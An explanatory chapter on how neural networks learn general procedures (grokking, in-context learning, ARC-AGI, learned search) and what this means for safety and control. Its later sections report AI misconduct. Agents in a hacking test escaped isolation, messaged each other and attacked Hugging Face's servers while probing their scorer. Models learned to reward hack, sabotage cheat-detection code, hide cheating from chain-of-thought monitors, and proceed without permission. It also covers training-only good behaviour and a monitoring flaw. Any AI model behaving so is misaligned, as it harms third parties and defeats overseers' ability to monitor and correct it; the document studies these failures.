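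Weight decay is not always necessary, since Power and colleagues' division network learned without it. But they found that it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization. Random noise in the updates may have a similar effect, since Power and colleagues found that adding some noise also helped.

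The amount of training data affects how long a network takes to generalise as well as the outcome. In one task that Power and colleagues studied, when the training set held about 25 to 30 per cent of all pairs, removing 1 per cent of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent multiplies the time by five to eight. With enough data, Nanda and colleagues saw accuracy on the training and held-out pairs rise together, without a delay. Long delays also seem less typical of natural data. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a somewhat unusual set-up.

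The variety of training examples can matter more than their number. In the taxi study, transformers trained on random walks through the city formed a more accurate map than those trained on sensible routes, probably because random walks include turns that no driver would choose. Similarly, if every sum in a training set has three digits, a rule about "the first digit" and a rule about "the hundreds digit" fit equally well until some two-digit and five-digit sums are added.

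A network's architecture determines which procedures it can easily implement. Ordinary attention made multiplication easy and led to the Clock algorithm, while fixed attention led to the Pizza algorithm. Power and colleagues also found that operations in which the order of the numbers doesn't matter usually needed less data, and they suggest this is partly because a transformer can easily ignore order.

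"Simple" must therefore mean simple for a particular network and training method. For a programmer, the simplest way to add modulo 113 is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. The network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, with no digits or built-in order, and learned a method that uses five circles and a set of cosines instead.

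## How training on many tasks yields a general procedure

The network that learned to add modulo 113 can add any two numbers in its table, but it can't do anything else. A learned procedure can be general to three different degrees:

- *New inputs of the same task.* A network that has learned one parity function gives the right answers for inputs outside its training set.
- *New tasks of a familiar kind.* A network that has trained on many parity functions receives some pairs from another one and works out which bits matter.
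- *New kinds of task.* The same network receives pairs from a rule that isn't a parity at all, such as putting the bits in order, and works out that rule.

Most results so far concern new inputs for a task the model was trained on. The strong claim would be far more useful if models could also learn new kinds of tasks, because people could then automate a new task by showing an existing model a few input-output examples.

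### Why many tasks can favour one procedure

Suppose a network trains on many linear functions, each with 20 weights. It could store every function, using 20 numbers for each, and look up the one that fits the current input-output pairs. Or it could learn a method for computing the weights from the pairs, which takes the same space however many functions there are. With enough functions, the method takes much less space than storing them all.

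Such a method needs input-output pairs when it is used. In-context learning puts these pairs in the model's input and leaves its weights fixed. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a language model that reads "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog". The model keeps nothing afterwards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares to a loss of long-term memory.

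### Linear functions in the prompt

In-context learning became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020, but it was unclear whether a language model learned new tasks this way or recognised tasks from its training text. Garg and colleagues studied the question with a small transformer of 9.5 million weights, trained only on sequences of pairs from random linear functions:

1. A program draws 20 random weights, which define a function.
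2. It draws random inputs of 20 numbers each and calculates their outputs.
3. The transformer reads the pairs in order and predicts each output before seeing it.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the transformer, and the next sequence uses a new function.

With two weights instead of 20, the prompt might show (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 5. The weights must then be 2 and 3, so the output for (2, 1) is 7. Twenty pairs are normally enough to determine 20 weights, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, makes no error after 20 pairs. The transformer's error on new functions was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

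Memorizing the training functions can't explain this. The transformer was trained on 32 million functions, and storing their weights would take 640 million numbers. Even the closest of those functions would give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 functions, which the network might have had room to store, the error was almost as low, although the closest of those functions would have given an error of about 0.5.

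But the transformer had not learned exact least squares. Least squares works for inputs of any size, but when the inputs were three times larger than in training, the transformer's error after 40 pairs rose to 0.58.

The same approach worked for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Given 100 input-output pairs from a new tree, a transformer had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used method for learning trees. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the sign of each input number, which was all the tree used. XGBoost learned from the 100 pairs alone, without the transformer's earlier training on a huge number of such trees.

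### Gradient descent inside a transformer

These experiments did not show how the transformer works out the function. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that the transformer internally runs gradient descent on a small model that exists only while the transformer reads the prompt. They proved that one layer of simplified attention can perform exactly one step of gradient descent.

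Suppose the task is again to triple a number. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the new input is 4.

- *Gradient descent* starts with w = 0 and uses half the average squared error as its loss. The slope is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6)/2 = −7.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, w becomes 1.5, so the prediction is 1.5 × 4 = 6.
- *Attention* compares the new input with each earlier one by multiplying them, which gives 4 and 8. It multiplies these by the earlier outputs, 3 and 6, to get 12 and 48. Their sum is 60, and a fixed weight of 0.1 turns this into 6.

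Both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. A second step of gradient descent moves the prediction to 9, closer to the right answer of 12, and a second layer can do the same. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random linear functions, it learned weights that matched their construction. They expected this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, partly because they left out a standard step of attention.

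Deeper transformers seem to use a faster method. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared a transformer's predictions after each layer with the steps of known algorithms. The best match was iterative Newton, which performs a kind of division using only multiplication and subtraction. To find 1/4, for example, it can start from 0.1 and repeatedly replace the guess m with 2m − 4m², which gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each middle layer did roughly three steps of this method, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent.

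A harder objection is that language models train on ordinary text rather than sequences of input-output pairs. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that the construction requires some weight matrices to be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, while those in LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, contain far fewer. LLaMA-7B's answers also changed with the order of the pairs, whereas gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order. They conclude that the idea that real language models learn in context by gradient descent remains unproved. That seems fair, although the small experiments show that ordinary training can produce a method for fitting functions.

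*Learning without training* (2025) describes a looser connection, in which the context has the same effect on a layer as a small temporary change to its weights. For example, if a layer doubles its input and the context changes that input from 3 to 4, the output is 8, the same as if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had changed from 2 to 8/3. But the context's effect can be described this way whatever the model does with it, so the description doesn't identify a learning method.

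### Recalling a task or working it out

A model can also use the pairs only to recognise a task it has stored. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested when this happens by varying the number of linear functions in training. They compared the transformer with two ideal methods:

- *Recall* averages the stored functions, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better.
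- *Ridge regression* is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. It works for any linear function.

Suppose the only training functions are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 4", and a new task is to double a number. The prompt gives one example, in which 1 becomes 2. At the noise level used in the experiments, recall estimates a multiplier of 1.01, because the stored multiplier 1 fits the example much better than 4 does. More examples only move the estimate closer to 1. Ridge regression estimates 1.6 from this example and 1.95 from ten like it.

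With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved as if it were recalling those functions and did badly on new ones. With many more, it approached ridge regression. Training on more sequences from the same functions moved it towards recall when the number of functions was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when the number was above it.

This is surprising because recalling the training functions gives the lowest possible training loss. A transformer above the threshold can handle new functions only because it has not fully minimised that loss. The threshold roughly doubled when Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of weights per function, even though the space of possible functions grows exponentially with that number. Adding weight decay lowered the threshold.

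*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the result as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In a simplified version, if recall saves 0.01 bits of loss per prediction but takes a million more bits to describe than a general method, it is worth the extra complexity only after 100 million predictions. With more training tasks, recall takes more bits to describe and saves less. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable numbers, almost perfectly predicted the behaviour of transformers throughout training in three kinds of task.

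The trade-off also explains why a transformer trained on a moderate number of tasks may first learn the general method and later replace it with recall, as the benefits of recall add up. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced both methods inside small networks trained on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before.

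For the general method, the network finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts what followed them. After A B A C A B A, for example, it gives B a probability of about two thirds. For recall, a separate circuit identifies which of the training rules produced the sequence. Gibson and colleagues identified these circuits by cutting connections one at a time and measuring how the predictions changed. Early in training, networks use a cruder general method, which only counts how often each symbol has appeared. What they learn next depends on two thresholds:

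| Number of training rules | What the network learns next |
|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | Recall, without first counting what follows each symbol |
| Between them | Counting what follows each symbol, then recall after more training |
| Above both | Counting what follows each symbol, apparently permanently |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms faster. The upper one seems to mark the point where the network can no longer store and retrieve the separate rules.

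This ability may not be unique to transformers. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies it in kernel regression, an older method that doesn't learn features. Like neural networks, kernel methods learn simple functions before complicated ones, so they can infer new tasks before they learn to recall the training tasks.

### Large language models

Recall and inference are much harder to tell apart in a large language model, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text. There is evidence for both. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that examples in a prompt could still help when their labels were random. The labels contained no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped the model recognise the kind of task.

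Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested models on functions they could not have seen. They drew random curves, added noise, and gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 points from each. The models' errors were mostly close to those of Gaussian-process regression, the ideal method if one knows how the curves were generated, and well below those of copying the nearest point. The models did about as well with inputs of four numbers as with inputs of one. The models with 14 and 32 billion weights did better than the one with 8 billion.

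So language models of modest size can fit new functions from input-output pairs. Their predictions tended toward functions that vary over short distances, and further training on smooth functions shifted this bias. But random curves are a simple family, and results with language models often depend on details of the experiment. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) says that this sensitivity often leads researchers to contradictory conclusions.

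### ARC-AGI and skill bought with data

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published a more direct test in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few input-output pairs of coloured grids and asks for the output grid for a new input. Here is an invented task of the same form, in which digits stand for colours, 0 is an empty cell and slashes separate rows. Real tasks usually have larger grids.

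| | First pair | Second pair | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 030 / 000 / 500 | 004 / 200 / 000 | 060 / 010 / 000 |
| Output | 000 / 000 / 530 | 000 / 000 / 204 | ? |

The coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the answer is 000 / 060 / 010. Neither example pair shows one cell landing on another, but people infer what happens from knowing how objects fall. A random guess would almost certainly be wrong, because a three-by-three grid with ten colours has a billion possible outputs.

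Chollet based the test on an argument he made the same year in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A high score on a task doesn't show that a system learns well, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knows. The scoring tasks are therefore kept private, and they are meant to need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

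ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, followed in 2025. That May, OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on a separate private set. In July 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5 per cent.

Some of this progress comes from better use of the pairs. Chollet and colleagues describe "refinement loops" as the defining theme of 2025. In such a loop, a system can propose a program for a task, check it against the example pairs, and revise it if an output is wrong.

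But the scores don't show how much of the performance came from earlier training. Developers can generate any number of grid puzzles and train on them, and a model that has already learned thousands of puzzle rules can use the pairs just to choose or combine them. In the weighted bound on sample size, earlier training gives the right rule a high starting probability. The transformer that beat XGBoost on decision trees had the same kind of advantage.

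A test in a new format gives better evidence, at least at first. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses small games without instructions, so a model has to play each game to find out what it is about. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. The models sometimes mistook a new game for one from their training data, much as recall retrieves the nearest stored function. They could also finish a level without learning how the game worked.

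These low scores support Chollet, because the models' huge stock of skills was almost useless in the new format. But that September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

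The test software can also contain skill that developers built in for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as saying that software made for the benchmark should not count, but general settings available to every customer should.

Astra's result makes it hard to argue that such models can't learn an unfamiliar game from experience. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of task, because outsiders can't check how many similar games its training included. The number of actions measures how much experience a model needed within a game, but not how much training came before. For many jobs, it makes no difference whether a model's skill came from earlier training on similar tasks, but it does matter for tasks that have few similar ones to train on.

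### Learned search

A program can also handle unfamiliar situations by searching, which means comparing possible courses of action before choosing one. Some networks learn to search without anyone programming them to do so.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck, so it pays to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. It had no built-in model of the game and no search routine. They looked for plans in three stages:

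1. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read parts of a plan from the network's internal values, such as the direction in which it would later push a box off a square.
2. They followed how these plans formed and changed as the network computed.
3. They altered the internal plans and found that the network's behaviour changed as a result.

The third stage matters most, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. The plans also appeared in training at the same time as the network began to play better with extra time to compute, which is another sign of search. Its method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

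In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found something similar in the network that suggests moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer that treats each square as a token. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced its internal values on one square with values from another board position. Replacing the values on the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on the network's choice. They also found parts of the attention mechanism that move information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

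They had picked puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information inside the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that it considers several lines, but both varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences can override the result of looking ahead, so a network may find the right move internally and still play another.

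### Learned optimisers

Evan Hubinger and several co-authors introduced the term "mesa-optimiser", meaning a learned optimiser, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. If training produces a network that does this, both the training method and the network are optimisers.

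A model produced by optimisation is not necessarily an optimiser itself. Gradient descent optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier usually just computes a label without comparing alternatives. Learned optimisers matter for safety because their objective could differ from the one used in training.

The evidence above meets parts of this definition. Von Oswald and colleagues call their transformers mesa-optimisers because they reduce the error on the pairs in the prompt. They fit the definition only in a narrow sense, since the network improves a linear function and has no plans about anything outside the prompt. The Sokoban network is a better example of search over plans. But the interventions changed only its plans, so they don't show whether it represents its goal separately from the habits that guide its search. The chess results show that future moves affect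 the network's choice, but not that it scores each line against an explicit objective.

Each of these networks also searches within a single game or family of functions, so none is evidence that a system pursues one objective across many kinds of task. A language model can search more broadly by writing out alternatives and comparing them. Its objective may then come from the user's instructions and change with the next request.

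## What general learned procedures mean for safety and control

Most programs fail on unfamiliar inputs by crashing or producing nonsense. A general learned procedure may keep working on such inputs but bring about something nobody wanted. The argument that this is a serious risk has four steps:

1. Examples and rewards determine a network's behaviour only on the kinds of input that training sampled.
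2. A general procedure also acts competently on other kinds of input.
3. Different aims can earn the same reward throughout training, so training may not determine which aim the network pursues elsewhere.
4. The network can therefore fail by competently pursuing the wrong aim.

The first step follows from counting the functions that fit the same input-output pairs. GPT-6 Astra's play in unfamiliar games supports the second. The third is weaker than it may sound, because a network's inductive bias might still favour the intended aim, just as it usually lets an image classifier recognise new cats. So the argument shows that a network could fail while remaining capable, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

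Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment but still acts competently, as if it were maximising a different reward. More precisely, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent's behaviour is, on average, more probable on the assumption that it pursues some reward than on the assumption that it follows a fixed rule with no aim.

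They think these failures might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to cause very bad outcomes. Incompetence can also kill, as when a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian, but an incompetent program can rarely get around people who are trying to stop it.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The layout of the levels varied widely, but in training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

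The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" earned the same reward on every training level, so a million more such levels would not have distinguished them. Moving right also seems easier to learn, probably because it doesn't require the network to recognise a coin.

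The share of coins collected can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. But an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

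- They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.
- They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

The second case is especially interesting because the agent had collected keys as a means to the rewarded goal, and it kept collecting them when doing so no longer helped.

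"Goal" here describes what an agent's behaviour tends to bring about, not something stored in its network. The CoinRun agent, for example, had one part that chose actions and another that predicted future reward, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin.

### How much variation is enough

Developers can remove an ambiguity by varying the training data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for it much more often in test levels, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level were enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere.

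A small share can be enough because an agent with the wrong aim loses reward whenever the two aims conflict. Two per cent of 100,000 training levels is 2,000, and an agent that ignores the coin and misses it about 40 per cent of the time would go unrewarded in about 800 of them. But no single percentage is safe for every task. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

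This remedy works best when someone has noticed the ambiguity, because developers can't deliberately vary a feature they haven't thought of. Suppose they notice that the wanted feature has always appeared with 20 others. If they vary all the features independently at random, each new example has a one-half chance of ruling out any given wrong feature. After 15 examples, the chance that any of the 20 still fits is below 1 in 1,000.

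A network sees all its training data while it is in training, so a policy of behaving well earns the same reward as a policy of behaving well only during training. Hubinger and his co-authors argued in their 2019 paper on learned optimisers that a system able to tell training from use might deliberately adopt the second policy. Developers can make training look more like use, but a capable model may still notice the difference.

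### Broad effects of narrow examples

Language models can draw very broad lessons from examples about a single subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers and users would want. Some gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

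According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The educational control is more informative because its code was also insecure. Writing a flaw that the user asked for is compatible with being helpful, but hiding one suggests a willingness to harm the user. The model seems to have learned both the outputs and something about the intention that would explain them.

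Later work confirmed the effect but found that many models don't show it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its tests, with the largest rise, 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception. It also trained 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion weights, each in two training runs. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became significantly misaligned in both runs, and six never did. It would be worrying if very large models were more prone to the effect, but two models are not much evidence of that.

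Rewards can have similar effects. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used rewards to train it on coding tasks that they had chosen from Anthropic's own training because these cheats worked on them. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on all of their other tests, although nobody had rewarded it for deception or sabotage. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

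In another version, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. As with the educational code, a different input changed what the model learned from the same behaviour. The documents about cheating make the experiment somewhat artificial, although ordinary text can also describe such cheats.

Desired behaviour also spreads beyond its examples. In 2022, OpenAI found that models trained to follow instructions almost entirely in English also followed instructions in other languages. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that desired behaviour generalises and that developers can train such failures away. Developers rely on broad generalisation whenever they expect a model to be honest about subjects its training examples never covered, so it is not a problem in itself.

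But a failure that seems to be gone may still be there. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard test with every mixture. But when a standing instruction mentioned coding, it gave misaligned answers again, and did so more often if the mixture had contained more insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. The good examples had apparently taught the models to behave well in similar contexts without removing the misalignment elsewhere.

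### What passing tests can establish

If a procedure passes 10,000 random tests without a failure, as in the earlier card-number example, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing all the tests is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

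| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

Whether 30,000 failures are acceptable depends on their consequences. A poor summary wastes a few minutes, but an agent with access to a hospital's computers could delete its records. If even one failure would be a disaster, no practical number of random tests gives enough assurance.

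The calculation also assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If each kind of input is at most 100 times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 100 times the rate in testing, so a limit of 0.03 per cent becomes 3 per cent. If some inputs in use never occur in testing, the tests give no limit on how often the model fails on them. For example, if the CoinRun agent passed 10,000 tests with the coin at the right end, the results would not show what it does when someone moves the coin.

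Tests are still good at finding common failures. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks may have had no solution.

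Stuck agents found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

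METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI gives more weight to attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident.

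METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They left much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though METR saw only small changes.

The incident partly fits the argument about capable failures. The agents stayed competent in a situation that nobody had planned, and they pursued a passing score far beyond the task. But this was not purely goal misgeneralisation, because training had rewarded some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced them, which is reward hacking. By contrast, OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation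 from tasks on which it had trained agents to work together.

Desired behaviour also generalised. Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. In a later evaluation, the instructions and software from its public product could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

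### Confining systems to bounded tasks

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can provide advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task, limited resources and a definite end, rather than as one agent with open-ended goals. A translation service, for example, doesn't need long-term plans, and people can combine it with other services to do larger jobs. But someone has to divide up the work and check what passes between the services.

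Critics doubt that people will accept this trade-off. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that choose their own actions will outperform those that only give advice, so competition will favour agents. Developments since then support him more than Drexler. Companies now train one general model for nearly everything and sell agents that work for hours, although users still give most of these agents limited jobs.

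In the Hugging Face incident, each agent had a bounded task with a definite end, but the limits existed only in its instructions and in the software around it. The learned procedure could do much more than the task required. OpenAI now also rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely, to try to build the limit into the model's own behaviour.

Isolation from the internet puts a firmer limit on what a system can affect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. This makes it harder to train models on tasks that need the live web. The isolation can also fail. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a configuration error gave a research model limited internet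 access in September, two months after the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

### Formal specifications and proofs

David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

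- *A world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- *A safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- *A verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Such a proof covers every input in the model. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops within 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres. If a simple program always brakes when an obstacle comes within half a metre, the robot will not hit a stationary obstacle, whatever its neural network outputs.

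But the proof depends on the world model. On a wet floor the brakes might slow the robot by only 0.5 metres per second every second, and it would then need a full metre to stop. Defenders reply that a world model can include such uncertainty and that the proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm. This helps with wet floors only if someone has included them in the model.

The objection is much more serious for open-ended work, where nobody knows how to write the safety specification either. In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that the physical world is too complicated to model and measure as precisely as strong guarantees would require. Anthropic also thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. For now, proofs are most useful for parts of a system with a clear specification, such as the software that isolates an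 agent from the network.

### Supervising steps instead of outcomes

Developers can also judge how a model reaches its answer. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers alone with feedback on each step, using school mathematics problems. Both produced about as many correct answers, but feedback on final answers needed fewer labels. In the previous best system, 14.0 per cent of solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. The best system in the new study, which used feedback on steps, reduced this to 3.4 per cent.

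Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found that feedback on individual steps also led to more correct answers. They trained a reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used it to choose among many attempted solutions to each competition problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent using a reward model trained on final answers.

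Rewarding individual steps requires many labels. People also have to recognise a bad step, which is difficult in work they couldn't do themselves. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried rewarding steps and given up. The company found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and to check, and that using a reward model led to reward hacking.

Supervising a model's reasoning can also make the model harder to monitor. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. Developers therefore have to choose between training the chain of thought to look good and keeping it as evidence of what the model is doing.

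OpenAI now favours keeping chains of thought as evidence. It says that its current monitoring of them would have raised an alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. But it is still a good reason not to train models in ways that teach them to hide their plans.

### Inspecting internals

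A model's internal values may reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, failed. The result is encouraging, but the training data may have helped as much as the weights, and the teams knew there was something to find.

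OpenAI already inspects its models' internal values on a large scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers examine these values at every token a monitored model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole monitoring system adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

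Such monitoring is difficult when dangerous runs are rare, even with an accurate classifier. Suppose one run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs but also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million runs, it will catch about 10 dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Every alarm must be checked quickly, and another unreliable model may do much of the checking.

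Classifiers are also learned from examples, so they may miss kinds of misbehaviour that their training didn't include. A full account of the learned procedure would avoid this, but researchers have such an account for only a few small networks. Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a satisfying explanation for only a minority of prompts. Inspection can currently find some specific warning signs but can't rule out others.

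### Safety cases for training runs

Since no single remedy is reliable, developers have to argue that several together are enough. Other industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

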